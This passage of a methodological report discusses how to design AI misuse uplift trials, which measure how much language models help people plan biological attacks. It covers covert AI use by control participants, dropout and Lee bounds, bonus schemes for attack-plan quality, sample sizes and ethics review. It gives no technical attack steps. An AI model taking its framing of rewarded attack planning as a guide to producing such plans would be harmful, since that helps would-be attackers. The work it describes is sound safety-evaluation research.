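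Low effort can also distort measures of ability. In the Active Site data, the reasoning test that best predicted success at growing cells came at the end of the trial, and only 127 of the 153 participants took it. A low score might reflect poor reasoning or low motivation after eight weeks, so some of the apparent effect of ability may be an effect of motivation. Giving the test before the trial would have reduced this problem.

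### Control participants who secretly use AI

People in the internet-only arm can save a lot of effort by breaking the rules and asking a chatbot. In Active Site's exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in this arm said they had used AI during the study, 2 of them once and 2 in no more than a quarter of sessions. Another 65 said they never had, and the remaining 7 did not answer. Excluding the 4 who reported using AI did not change any of the trial's conclusions.

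Surveys that ask participants whether they used AI probably miss some who did. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) recruited 250 online workers in July and August 2025 for short surveys about drones and recorded what they copied and pasted. It flagged people who copied the questions and pasted in outside text, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using AI. It flagged 8% of the people who took the basic survey on the recruitment site Prolific and 84% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. All 150 Prolific participants across three versions of the survey denied using AI.

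The Mechanical Turk figure reflects that site more than people in general, since 41% of those workers had closely related internet addresses and may have been working together. Neither figure is a good estimate for an uplift study, because the basic survey did not forbid AI. Xu and Malkin asked another 50 Prolific participants not to use AI and flagged none of them. That is encouraging, but with only 50 people the true rate could still be around 6%, and their method would miss someone who read an answer on a phone and typed it in.

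Checking for unusually fast answers would not have identified the suspected AI users either. They took a median of about ten minutes, compared with about six for everyone else, although the difference could be due to chance. They also did worse on a simple comprehension question (67% correct against 91%), which suggests that many weren't paying much attention.

Researchers often fail to notice when participants submit AI-generated answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers had seen AI-generated ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so some less experienced researchers may have missed them. Only five of the 44 used detection software, and no such software is reliable in every case.

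Cheating is much harder in a supervised laboratory than in an online survey, and Active Site's firewalls blocked AI during sessions. A two-day planning exercise that people complete at home has no such protection. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that control participants can also get help from AI without meaning to, because search engines now include it and people use it to write web pages.

There is a simple way to estimate how much covert use matters. Divide the measured difference between the arms by the difference in the share of people who used AI:

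effect of using AI = (difference in success) / (share using AI in the model arm − share using AI in the internet-only arm)

At Active Site, 75 of the 77 people in the model arm used the models (97.4%), and 4 of the 76 in the internet-only arm admitted using AI (5.3%). The arms differed by 13.6 percentage points in success at growing cells. Dividing this by the 92.1-point difference in AI use gives an estimated effect of using AI of about 14.7 points. The estimate would be 16.4 points if the seven people in the internet-only arm who gave no answer had all used AI too, and about 20 if 30% of that arm had secretly used it.

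These corrections are probably too large, because they count someone who asked ChatGPT one question as having used it for eight weeks. The formula also assumes that assignment to an arm affects results only through AI use. If disappointment makes people without models try less hard, it accounts for part of the 13.6 points, and dividing by 0.921 inflates that part too.

### Developers who won't work without AI

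In a METR experiment that began in August 2025, 57 experienced software developers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One wrote, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. METR thought that cutting the pay from $150 an hour in its first experiment to $50 had probably made people choosier, but that higher expectations of AI were the main cause. It estimated that AI reduced working time by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first experiment and by 4% for the new recruits. Both ranges of uncertainty included no effect, and METR considered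 the results unreliable.

The same reluctance would bias an uplift study in the opposite direction. METR measured how long tasks took, so if developers abandon the most tedious tasks when they can't use AI, the average leaves out those long times and working without AI looks faster than it is. An uplift study normally counts an abandoned task as a failure, so discouraged participants who give up in the internet-only arm make AI look more useful.

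Participants in an uplift study usually can't choose their tasks, so they can't withhold any. They can still refuse to join, and Active Site accepted only people who agreed to random assignment. The people who most disliked the idea of eight weeks without AI may not have applied. Their absence changes who is in the study but doesn't make the arms unequal. People who lose motivation after assignment are a bigger problem.

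*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the control arm the same interface with the AI features switched off. This is sensible if the interface itself might help people, but it won't improve morale much, because the disabled chat box reminds participants every day that the other arm has AI. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which seem more likely to keep reluctant people working.

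### Why not compare only the people who worked hard?

Committed attackers work hard, but discarding idle participants to match them can bias the comparison, because access to the model may affect who works hard.

Suppose each arm has 100 people. Forty are keen and will work hard with or without a chatbot, and half of them succeed. Another 30 are less able and will work hard only if a chatbot gets them started, in which case a fifth of them succeed. The remaining 30 never work hard. Nobody succeeds without working hard, and the chatbot helps only by getting people started.

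| | With chatbot | Internet only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success among everyone | 26 of 100 (26%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | +6 points |
| Success among hard workers | 26 of 70 (37%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | −13 points |

The chatbot helped six people succeed who would otherwise have failed, and it harmed nobody. Comparing only the hard workers makes it appear harmful, because those in the model arm include 30 less able people whose counterparts in the other arm did not work hard. With different numbers, the same mistake could make a useless chatbot look helpful.

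Organisers can avoid this by measuring diligence before they assign anyone to an arm. They could give all recruits an hour of dull but easy work, such as checking a long table for errors, and note who does it properly. The chatbot can't have influenced that result, so organisers can fairly compare the diligent people in one arm with those in the other. An hour's diligence is an imperfect guide to eight weeks of it, but people chosen this way should at least be a little more like a committed attacker than the average recruit is.

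### Who left the Active Site trial?

*Attrition*, the loss of participants before a study ends, causes the same difficulty. Of the 153 people in the Active Site trial, 25 left early or missed too many sessions. An *intention-to-treat analysis* compares everyone as originally assigned, including those 25. A *per-protocol analysis* compares only the people who took part as planned, which in this trial meant attending at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finishing all five tasks early. For growing cells, the two analyses gave noticeably different results:

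| Who is included | With models | Internet only | Difference | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone randomised | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 13.6 points | 0.059 |
| Those who took part as planned | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 17.2 points | 0.025 |

P is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of the models. By the usual 5% standard, the per-protocol result is significant and the intention-to-treat result is not. An organiser who chose between them after seeing the results could report whichever finding they preferred. Hong and colleagues committed to the intention-to-treat analysis before they learned who was in which arm, so the 13.6 points are the main result.

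The lower P value is also less impressive than it looks. Hong and colleagues counted only gaps in favour of the models, as they had planned. A test that counted gaps in both directions would give about 0.05, the significance threshold. They also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, so one result below 0.05 is not very surprising.

The intention-to-treat analysis shows what happens when a group like this gets access to models, including the people who quit. The per-protocol analysis covers only those who didn't quit, who may matter more to someone worried about committed attackers. But random assignment made the original 77 and 76 people comparable, and it doesn't guarantee that the 64 who remained in each arm were. People may have left the internet-only arm because they were stuck, and the model arm because the models kept misleading them.

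### Putting limits on the damage from dropouts

In 2009, the economist David Lee published a method for calculating how much such differences could matter. It estimates the effect on people who would have stayed in the study whichever arm they were in. The arm that kept a larger share of its people includes some who would have left if they had been in the other arm. Nobody can identify these extra people, so the analyst calculates the effect twice, removing the right number of people first as if they had all succeeded and then as if they had all failed. The two results are called *Lee bounds*.

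The internet-only arm kept 64 of 76 people (84.2%) and the model arm kept 64 of 77 (83.1%). The share to remove from the internet-only arm is

(84.2 − 83.1) / 84.2 = 1.3%

which comes to 0.8 of a person, or one person after rounding.

- If that person succeeded, 39 of the remaining 63 succeeded (61.9%), and the difference between the arms is 79.7 − 61.9 = 17.8 points.
- If that person failed, 40 of the remaining 63 succeeded (63.5%), and the difference is 79.7 − 63.5 = 16.2 points.

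The effect on people who would have stayed in either arm is therefore between about 16 and 18 points. This range is narrow because the arms lost almost the same share of people, and it accounts only for dropouts. Chance is a much larger source of uncertainty here, since the 95% interval for the per-protocol difference runs from about 1 to 32 points.

Lee bounds also assume that assignment to an arm affects people's willingness to stay in only one direction. In this case, everyone who stayed with the models must also have been willing to stay without them. That is far from certain, because people in the internet-only arm could leave out of discouragement. If five people left that arm because they had no chatbot, and five left the other arm because the models gave them bad advice, and all ten would have stayed in the opposite arm, the totals would still match and the bounds would still be narrow.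 But the two groups of 64 who stayed would no longer be the same kind of people.

Without this assumption, an analyst can say very little, because nobody knows what the 25 people would have achieved if they had kept coming. If all 13 from the model arm would have failed and all 12 from the internet-only arm would have succeeded, the models would have lowered the success rate by 2 points. In the opposite case, they would have raised it by 30 points. Both extremes are implausible, since the published figures imply that only two of the absentees in each arm managed to grow cells, but they show how much the narrow range depends on the assumption.

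Unequal dropout widens the bounds even if the assumption holds. If eight more people had quit the internet-only arm, leaving 56, of whom 35 succeeded, the success rate there would still be 62.5%, and a simple comparison would still show a gap of 17.2 points. But the model arm would have kept a larger share of its people, so the analyst would have to remove about seven of its 64. The gap would be 15 points if those seven had all succeeded (leaving 44 successes among 57 people) and 27 points if they had all failed (leaving 51 among 57).

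It is therefore worth spending money to keep people in the study, or at least to bring dropouts back for one final test. Organisers should also ask them why they left. If several people in the internet-only arm say they left because they were tired of working without AI, readers should not put much trust in narrow bounds.

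## How could a bonus for plan quality be built and tested?

*STREAM (ChemBio)* advises organisers to give participants about as much motivation as a determined attacker would have. It suggests paying an hourly rate that suits their skills, plus bonuses for reaching milestones. Bonuses are easy to arrange when the milestone is a physical result, such as a dish of living cells. An attack plan only receives a mark from judges, so organisers have to decide how to convert marks into bonuses.

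The standard's sample text shows how little a bonus can add to hourly pay. In a hypothetical test lasting up to eight hours, experts earn $200 an hour, plus $50 for scoring above 60%, $100 for above 70% or $200 for above 80%. The top bonus equals one hour's pay, so an expert could earn the same amount by taking an hour longer.

### Four ways to pay for a mark

Suppose judges mark plans out of 10, the average mark is 4 and the standard deviation is 2 points. Ten more hours of work would improve a typical participant's plan by half a point. At a piece rate of $200 a point, the participant would earn $100 for those hours, or $10 an hour. With a threshold bonus of $1,000 for a mark that only 5% of participants reach, the extra half point would raise their chance of earning the bonus from 5% to about 8%. That increase is worth $30 on average, or $3 an hour.

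But the piece rate in this example also costs ten times as much. An average plan would earn $800, while the threshold bonus costs about $80 per participant if 8% of them pass. The ranking changes if every scheme has the same budget:

| Scheme costing about $80 per participant | Average reward for ten more hours | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment of $80 | $0 | $0 |
| Piece rate of $20 a point | $10 | $1 |
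| $60 for each point above 3 | $22 | $2.20 |
| $1,000 for a mark that 5% reach | $30 | $3 |
| $800 for the best of ten plans | $35 | $3.50 |

(These figures assume that marks follow a bell curve.)

The last row describes a tournament. Scoring half a point higher raises a typical participant's chance of winning from 10% to about 14%, provided the other nine don't also work harder. If they all do, each participant's chance stays at 10%, and the organisers get ten better plans for the same $800.

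These averages overstate how attractive the large prizes would feel. For the threshold bonus, $30 is the average gain from a three-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning $1,000. In DellaVigna and Pope's key-pressing experiment, a small chance of a large prize motivated participants less than a certain payment of equal expected value. Someone who expects a mark of 2 has almost no reason to try for either prize. A piece rate gives that person a reason to improve, and paying only for points above a low mark is a reasonable compromise. Fixed pay gives participants no financial reason to improve their plans, but it leaves them free to try an approach that might fail.

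### What if the judges disagree?

A bonus works only if participants believe that better work will get a better mark. If disagreement between judges widens the standard deviation of marks from 2 points to 3, luck counts for more. Participants then earn about $2.20 an hour for the ten extra hours in the tournament, instead of $3.50. Under the threshold bonus, they earn $2 an hour instead of $3, if the organisers adjust the pass mark so that 5% still reach it.

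Random disagreement between judges doesn't change the average reward from a piece rate, but each participant gets only one mark. RAND's judges revised their marks by more than half a point on average after their discussion. A revision that large would cancel the reward for ten hours' work, and participants who knew this might reasonably decide not to make the effort.

If four judges mark each plan independently and the organisers average their marks, the tournament's reward recovers to about $3 an hour. But averaging can't correct a bias that all the judges share, such as a liking for long plans. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends outcomes that depend as little as possible on an observer's judgement. Organisers could apply this to parts of a written plan, for example by paying for correct arithmetic and for cited sources that support the plan's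 claims.

### Ranking people only within their own arm

A tournament across both arms would be a mistake, because people without the model would compete against people with it. Suppose the best tenth of all plans earn $1,000 each, and the model raises the average mark by 1 point.

| Who competes | Chance of a prize | Chance after ten more hours | Reward per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both arms together: people without the model | 5.8% | 9.3% | $3.50 |
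| Both arms together: people with the model | 14.2% | 20.6% | $6.40 |
| Each arm separately: everyone | 10% | 15.1% | $5.10 |

If participants will work the extra hours for $5 an hour but not for $4, only those in the model arm will work them in the combined tournament. Their plans improve by half a point, so the measured uplift rises from 1 point to 1.5. With separate rankings, participants in both arms have the same reason to work the extra hours, so both arms' plans improve by half a point and the measured uplift stays at 1.

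A single pass mark for both arms causes a similar imbalance. Organisers could set a lower mark for the internet-only arm, but they would have to guess how much lower before seeing any plans. Ranking within each arm avoids this guess. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025) describes an experiment in which the pass mark was the median score in a group of 100 people, calculated after all of them had finished, so about half would earn the bonus however hard the test was.

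Organisers should explain the separate rankings at the start, because someone in the model arm may otherwise feel cheated when a weaker plan from the other arm wins. Tournaments are also riskier in a shared laboratory. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that one participant can contaminate equipment and spoil the next user's samples, and people competing for a prize have less reason to clean up carefully for their rivals.

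### Paying for padding

Any bonus for marks encourages people to write for the judges, and a chatbot makes this much easier. Suppose the marking scheme has 20 items worth half a point each, and a participant's plan leaves out four. With a chatbot, they can add a plausible paragraph on each within minutes. If the judges give each paragraph half credit, the plan gains 1 point, as much as the model's entire effect in the example above. Someone without a chatbot might need an afternoon to do the same. The bonus would then increase the measured uplift without making the plans more likely to work.

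A page limit would help, and so would deducting enough marks for errors that a careless paragraph scores lower than a missing one. Organisers could also keep the detailed marking scheme to themselves and tell participants only that judges reward plans that would work. Judges could question participants about their plans before deciding on the bonus, but that would penalise participants who can't explain a sound plan, and an attacker doesn't have to explain a plan to a judge.

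*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that uplift studies include an "AI alone" condition, in which the model does the task by itself, partly to identify cases where a participant just passes on the model's output. If a bonus raises marks in the model arm only to the level the model reaches alone, participants may have responded to the bonus by copying more.

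### Rewards for intermediate steps

A bonus for finishing a whole project gives people little reason to work harder if hardly anyone finishes. In a three-step project, suppose a participant has a 20% chance of completing each step, and that harder work would raise this to 30%. A $900 bonus for completing all three steps is worth $7.20 on average without the extra work and $24.30 with it, a gain of about $17. A payment of $300 per step is worth $180 without the extra work and $270 with it, a gain of $90, but it costs the organisers far more.

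The Los Alamos pilot's organisers recommend tasks that very few people, or none, can complete without AI, which leaves room to measure uplift. A completion bonus on such a task would give the internet-only arm almost no incentive. The organisers also recommend dividing the work into segments that participants can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Paying for each segment would give someone who fails on the first day a reason to keep trying on the second.

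Such payments can also give away information. Participants can learn the steps from the list of payments, while an attacker would have to work them out or ask a chatbot. Prompt payment also confirms that a step has worked, whereas Aum Shinrikyo's members spent years not knowing whether their biological agents worked. Both kinds of help could reduce the measured uplift by giving the internet-only arm guidance that the model would otherwise have supplied. Organisers can limit this by defining steps by their results rather than their methods, and by paying for all of them at the end. They should also pay more for later steps, or participants may complete the easy ones and stop.

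### Has any uplift study varied its pay?

The published accounts of the misuse uplift trials by RAND, OpenAI, Anthropic, Active Site and Scale AI do not mention randomly varying participants' pay. Unpublished trials may have tried it. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Three of the 16 studies they discussed were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons.

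Researchers who study how people make decisions with AI have paid more attention to incentives. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of 97 papers in that field, found that 36 mentioned using or manipulating incentives for a particular purpose, usually to make the experiment more realistic. Some compared high and low bonuses.

*ChatBench* (2025), a study of how people answer benchmark questions with a chatbot's help, comes closer to an uplift study. Its researchers paid everyone $5 to complete the task. One pilot, with 100 people, offered no bonus, and another paid an extra 10 cents per correct answer, up to $1.30. People offered the bonus had slightly longer conversations with the chatbot and seemed to try slightly harder, and the researchers saw no evidence of cheating. They kept the bonus for the main study but concluded that their results were not very sensitive to it. This is mildly reassuring,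 but $1.30 is a small incentive, and the two pilots' participants may have differed in other ways.

### Randomising the model and the bonus together

The direct test is to randomise both things at once, which creates four groups:

| | Fixed pay | Bonus for quality |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | A | B |
| With model | C | D |

With fixed pay, uplift is C − A, the difference between the average marks of those groups. With a bonus it is D − B. The bonus changes uplift by

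(D − B) − (C − A)

This quantity, called an *interaction*, is much harder to measure than uplift itself, because it combines the chance variation of four averages instead of two. With a standard deviation of 2 points, 126 people in total give an 80% chance of detecting a model effect of 1 point. The same chance of detecting a 1-point interaction requires 126 people in each of the four groups, or 504 in total.

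Even a study with 504 people could reliably detect only a large change in uplift. If the model adds 1 point when pay is fixed, a 1-point interaction means that the bonus doubles uplift. Detecting an increase from 1 point to 1.5 would take four times as many people, about 2,016.

Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of how much language models help people with harmful tasks. Four give no sample size, and the largest of the others had 100 participants. With 100 people split into four groups, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting the interaction only if it were at least about 2.2 points. Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that safety studies should aim for 95% power, which would raise the required sample from 504 to about 832.

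A trial that finds no significant interaction has not shown that pay doesn't matter. With 504 participants, even an estimate of exactly zero would have a 95% interval running from a reduction of 0.7 points to an increase of 0.7. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests for such results, in which researchers decide beforehand which changes are too small to matter and then test whether the true change is within that range.

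The same 504 people would provide a better estimate of the bonus's average effect on marks. Comparing the 252 who could earn it with the 252 who couldn't, across both arms, would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a point.

A large AI company could afford the wages for such a planning exercise. Paying 504 people $50 an hour for 16 hours would cost about $403,000, before bonuses and judges' fees. A laboratory version would be harder to arrange, since it would need more than three times as many participants as the Active Site trial. METR reports that most of that trial's costs were fixed and that letting the same participants use another model would have been straightforward, but measuring an interaction requires more participants, who would all need laboratory space.

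Organisers could use fewer people by giving each participant a bonus on some tasks and fixed pay on others. But participants might then save their energy for the bonus tasks, which would exaggerate the bonus's effect. Assigning the bonus and fixed pay to separate groups avoids this, provided the groups don't compare terms. Practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested staggering schedules to keep the arms of a trial apart, which would also suit groups on different pay.

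### A cheaper test without the model

Organisers could instead vary pay only among people without the model. With 63 people on fixed pay and 63 who can earn a bonus, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference. They would need about 502 people in total for the same chance of detecting a half-point difference.

This test shows whether ordinary pay leads organisers to underestimate what people can do with the internet alone. That matters most when a developer reports uplift as a ratio, as Anthropic did. The result would stay useful longer than a measurement of any particular model, although search engines are changing too. The test doesn't require a model with its safeguards removed, so a university could run it without a developer's cooperation.

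Testing a bonus only in the internet-only arm can't show how it changes uplift. Suppose that without a bonus, the internet-only arm averages 4 and the model arm averages 5. If a bonus raised the internet-only average to 5, it might raise the model arm's average to 6, leaving uplift unchanged, or to 7, doubling it. Still, if even a generous bonus made little difference to the internet-only arm, it would be harder to attribute apparent uplift to low effort by participants without AI.

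Secret use of AI would be a bigger problem for this test than for most, because the bonus gives participants a reason to consult a chatbot. Paskov and colleagues write that incentives make motivation more realistic but also give people in the control arm a reason to cheat. Their interviewees suggested restricted computers and an amnesty after the study, so that people could admit to breaking the rules without penalty. The amnesty would work only if participants could also keep the bonus, because otherwise those who had won it by cheating would have the most to lose by confessing.

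### Is it ethical to pay for a better attack plan?

US rules for federally funded research on people require researchers to minimise the possibility of "coercion or undue influence" when they ask for consent. Ethics boards usually worry that a large payment will persuade someone to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse. Writing a plan carries little physical risk, so a $1,000 bonus is easier to justify for a written plan than for laboratory work, where it could tempt a novice to rush or hide an accident. Organisers could make safe conduct a condition of any laboratory bonus and promise not to penalise people who report mistakes.

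How participants earn the bonus matters as well as its size. Paying for individual steps puts less pressure on them to stay in the study than a completion bonus does, provided those who withdraw can keep what they have already earned.

Private companies may not be legally required to seek ethical review. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends seeking it anyway, and the study's organisers obtained approval from their laboratory's review board before enrolling anyone.

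A bonus for plan quality could also mean paying participants more for plans that would kill more people. Organisers can avoid this by fixing the target and scale of the attack in advance and basing the bonus only on whether the technical steps are sound. Better still, they can attach the bonus to a harmless task that requires similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend such substitutes on ethical grounds, but caution that results on them don't always predict performance on the real task. A harmless task would also reveal little about how participants choose among an attacker's aims and methods. Fixed pay may be the only acceptable choice for that part of the exercise, even if participants put less effort into it.

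Participants also leave the study knowing more than when they arrived, and they can learn something about the quality of their plans from the bonus. Someone who receives $1,000 for passing a threshold learns that experts thought the plan might work. Winning a tournament reveals less, because the best of ten plans may still be hopeless. Organisers could reveal even less by giving participants a lottery ticket for each point, so that people with poor plans sometimes win, but the uncertain reward would probably motivate people less. Under any scheme, participants should work on the organisers' computers and leave their plans and notes behind.

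A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed advisory boards to review the information hazards of such studies, with national security advisers for work on bioterrorism. The same board could approve the bonus terms before recruitment begins and decide which results should go only to vetted readers. Organisers can publish the hourly rate and bonus formula in full even when the plans have to stay secret, because pay terms don't help anyone build a weapon.
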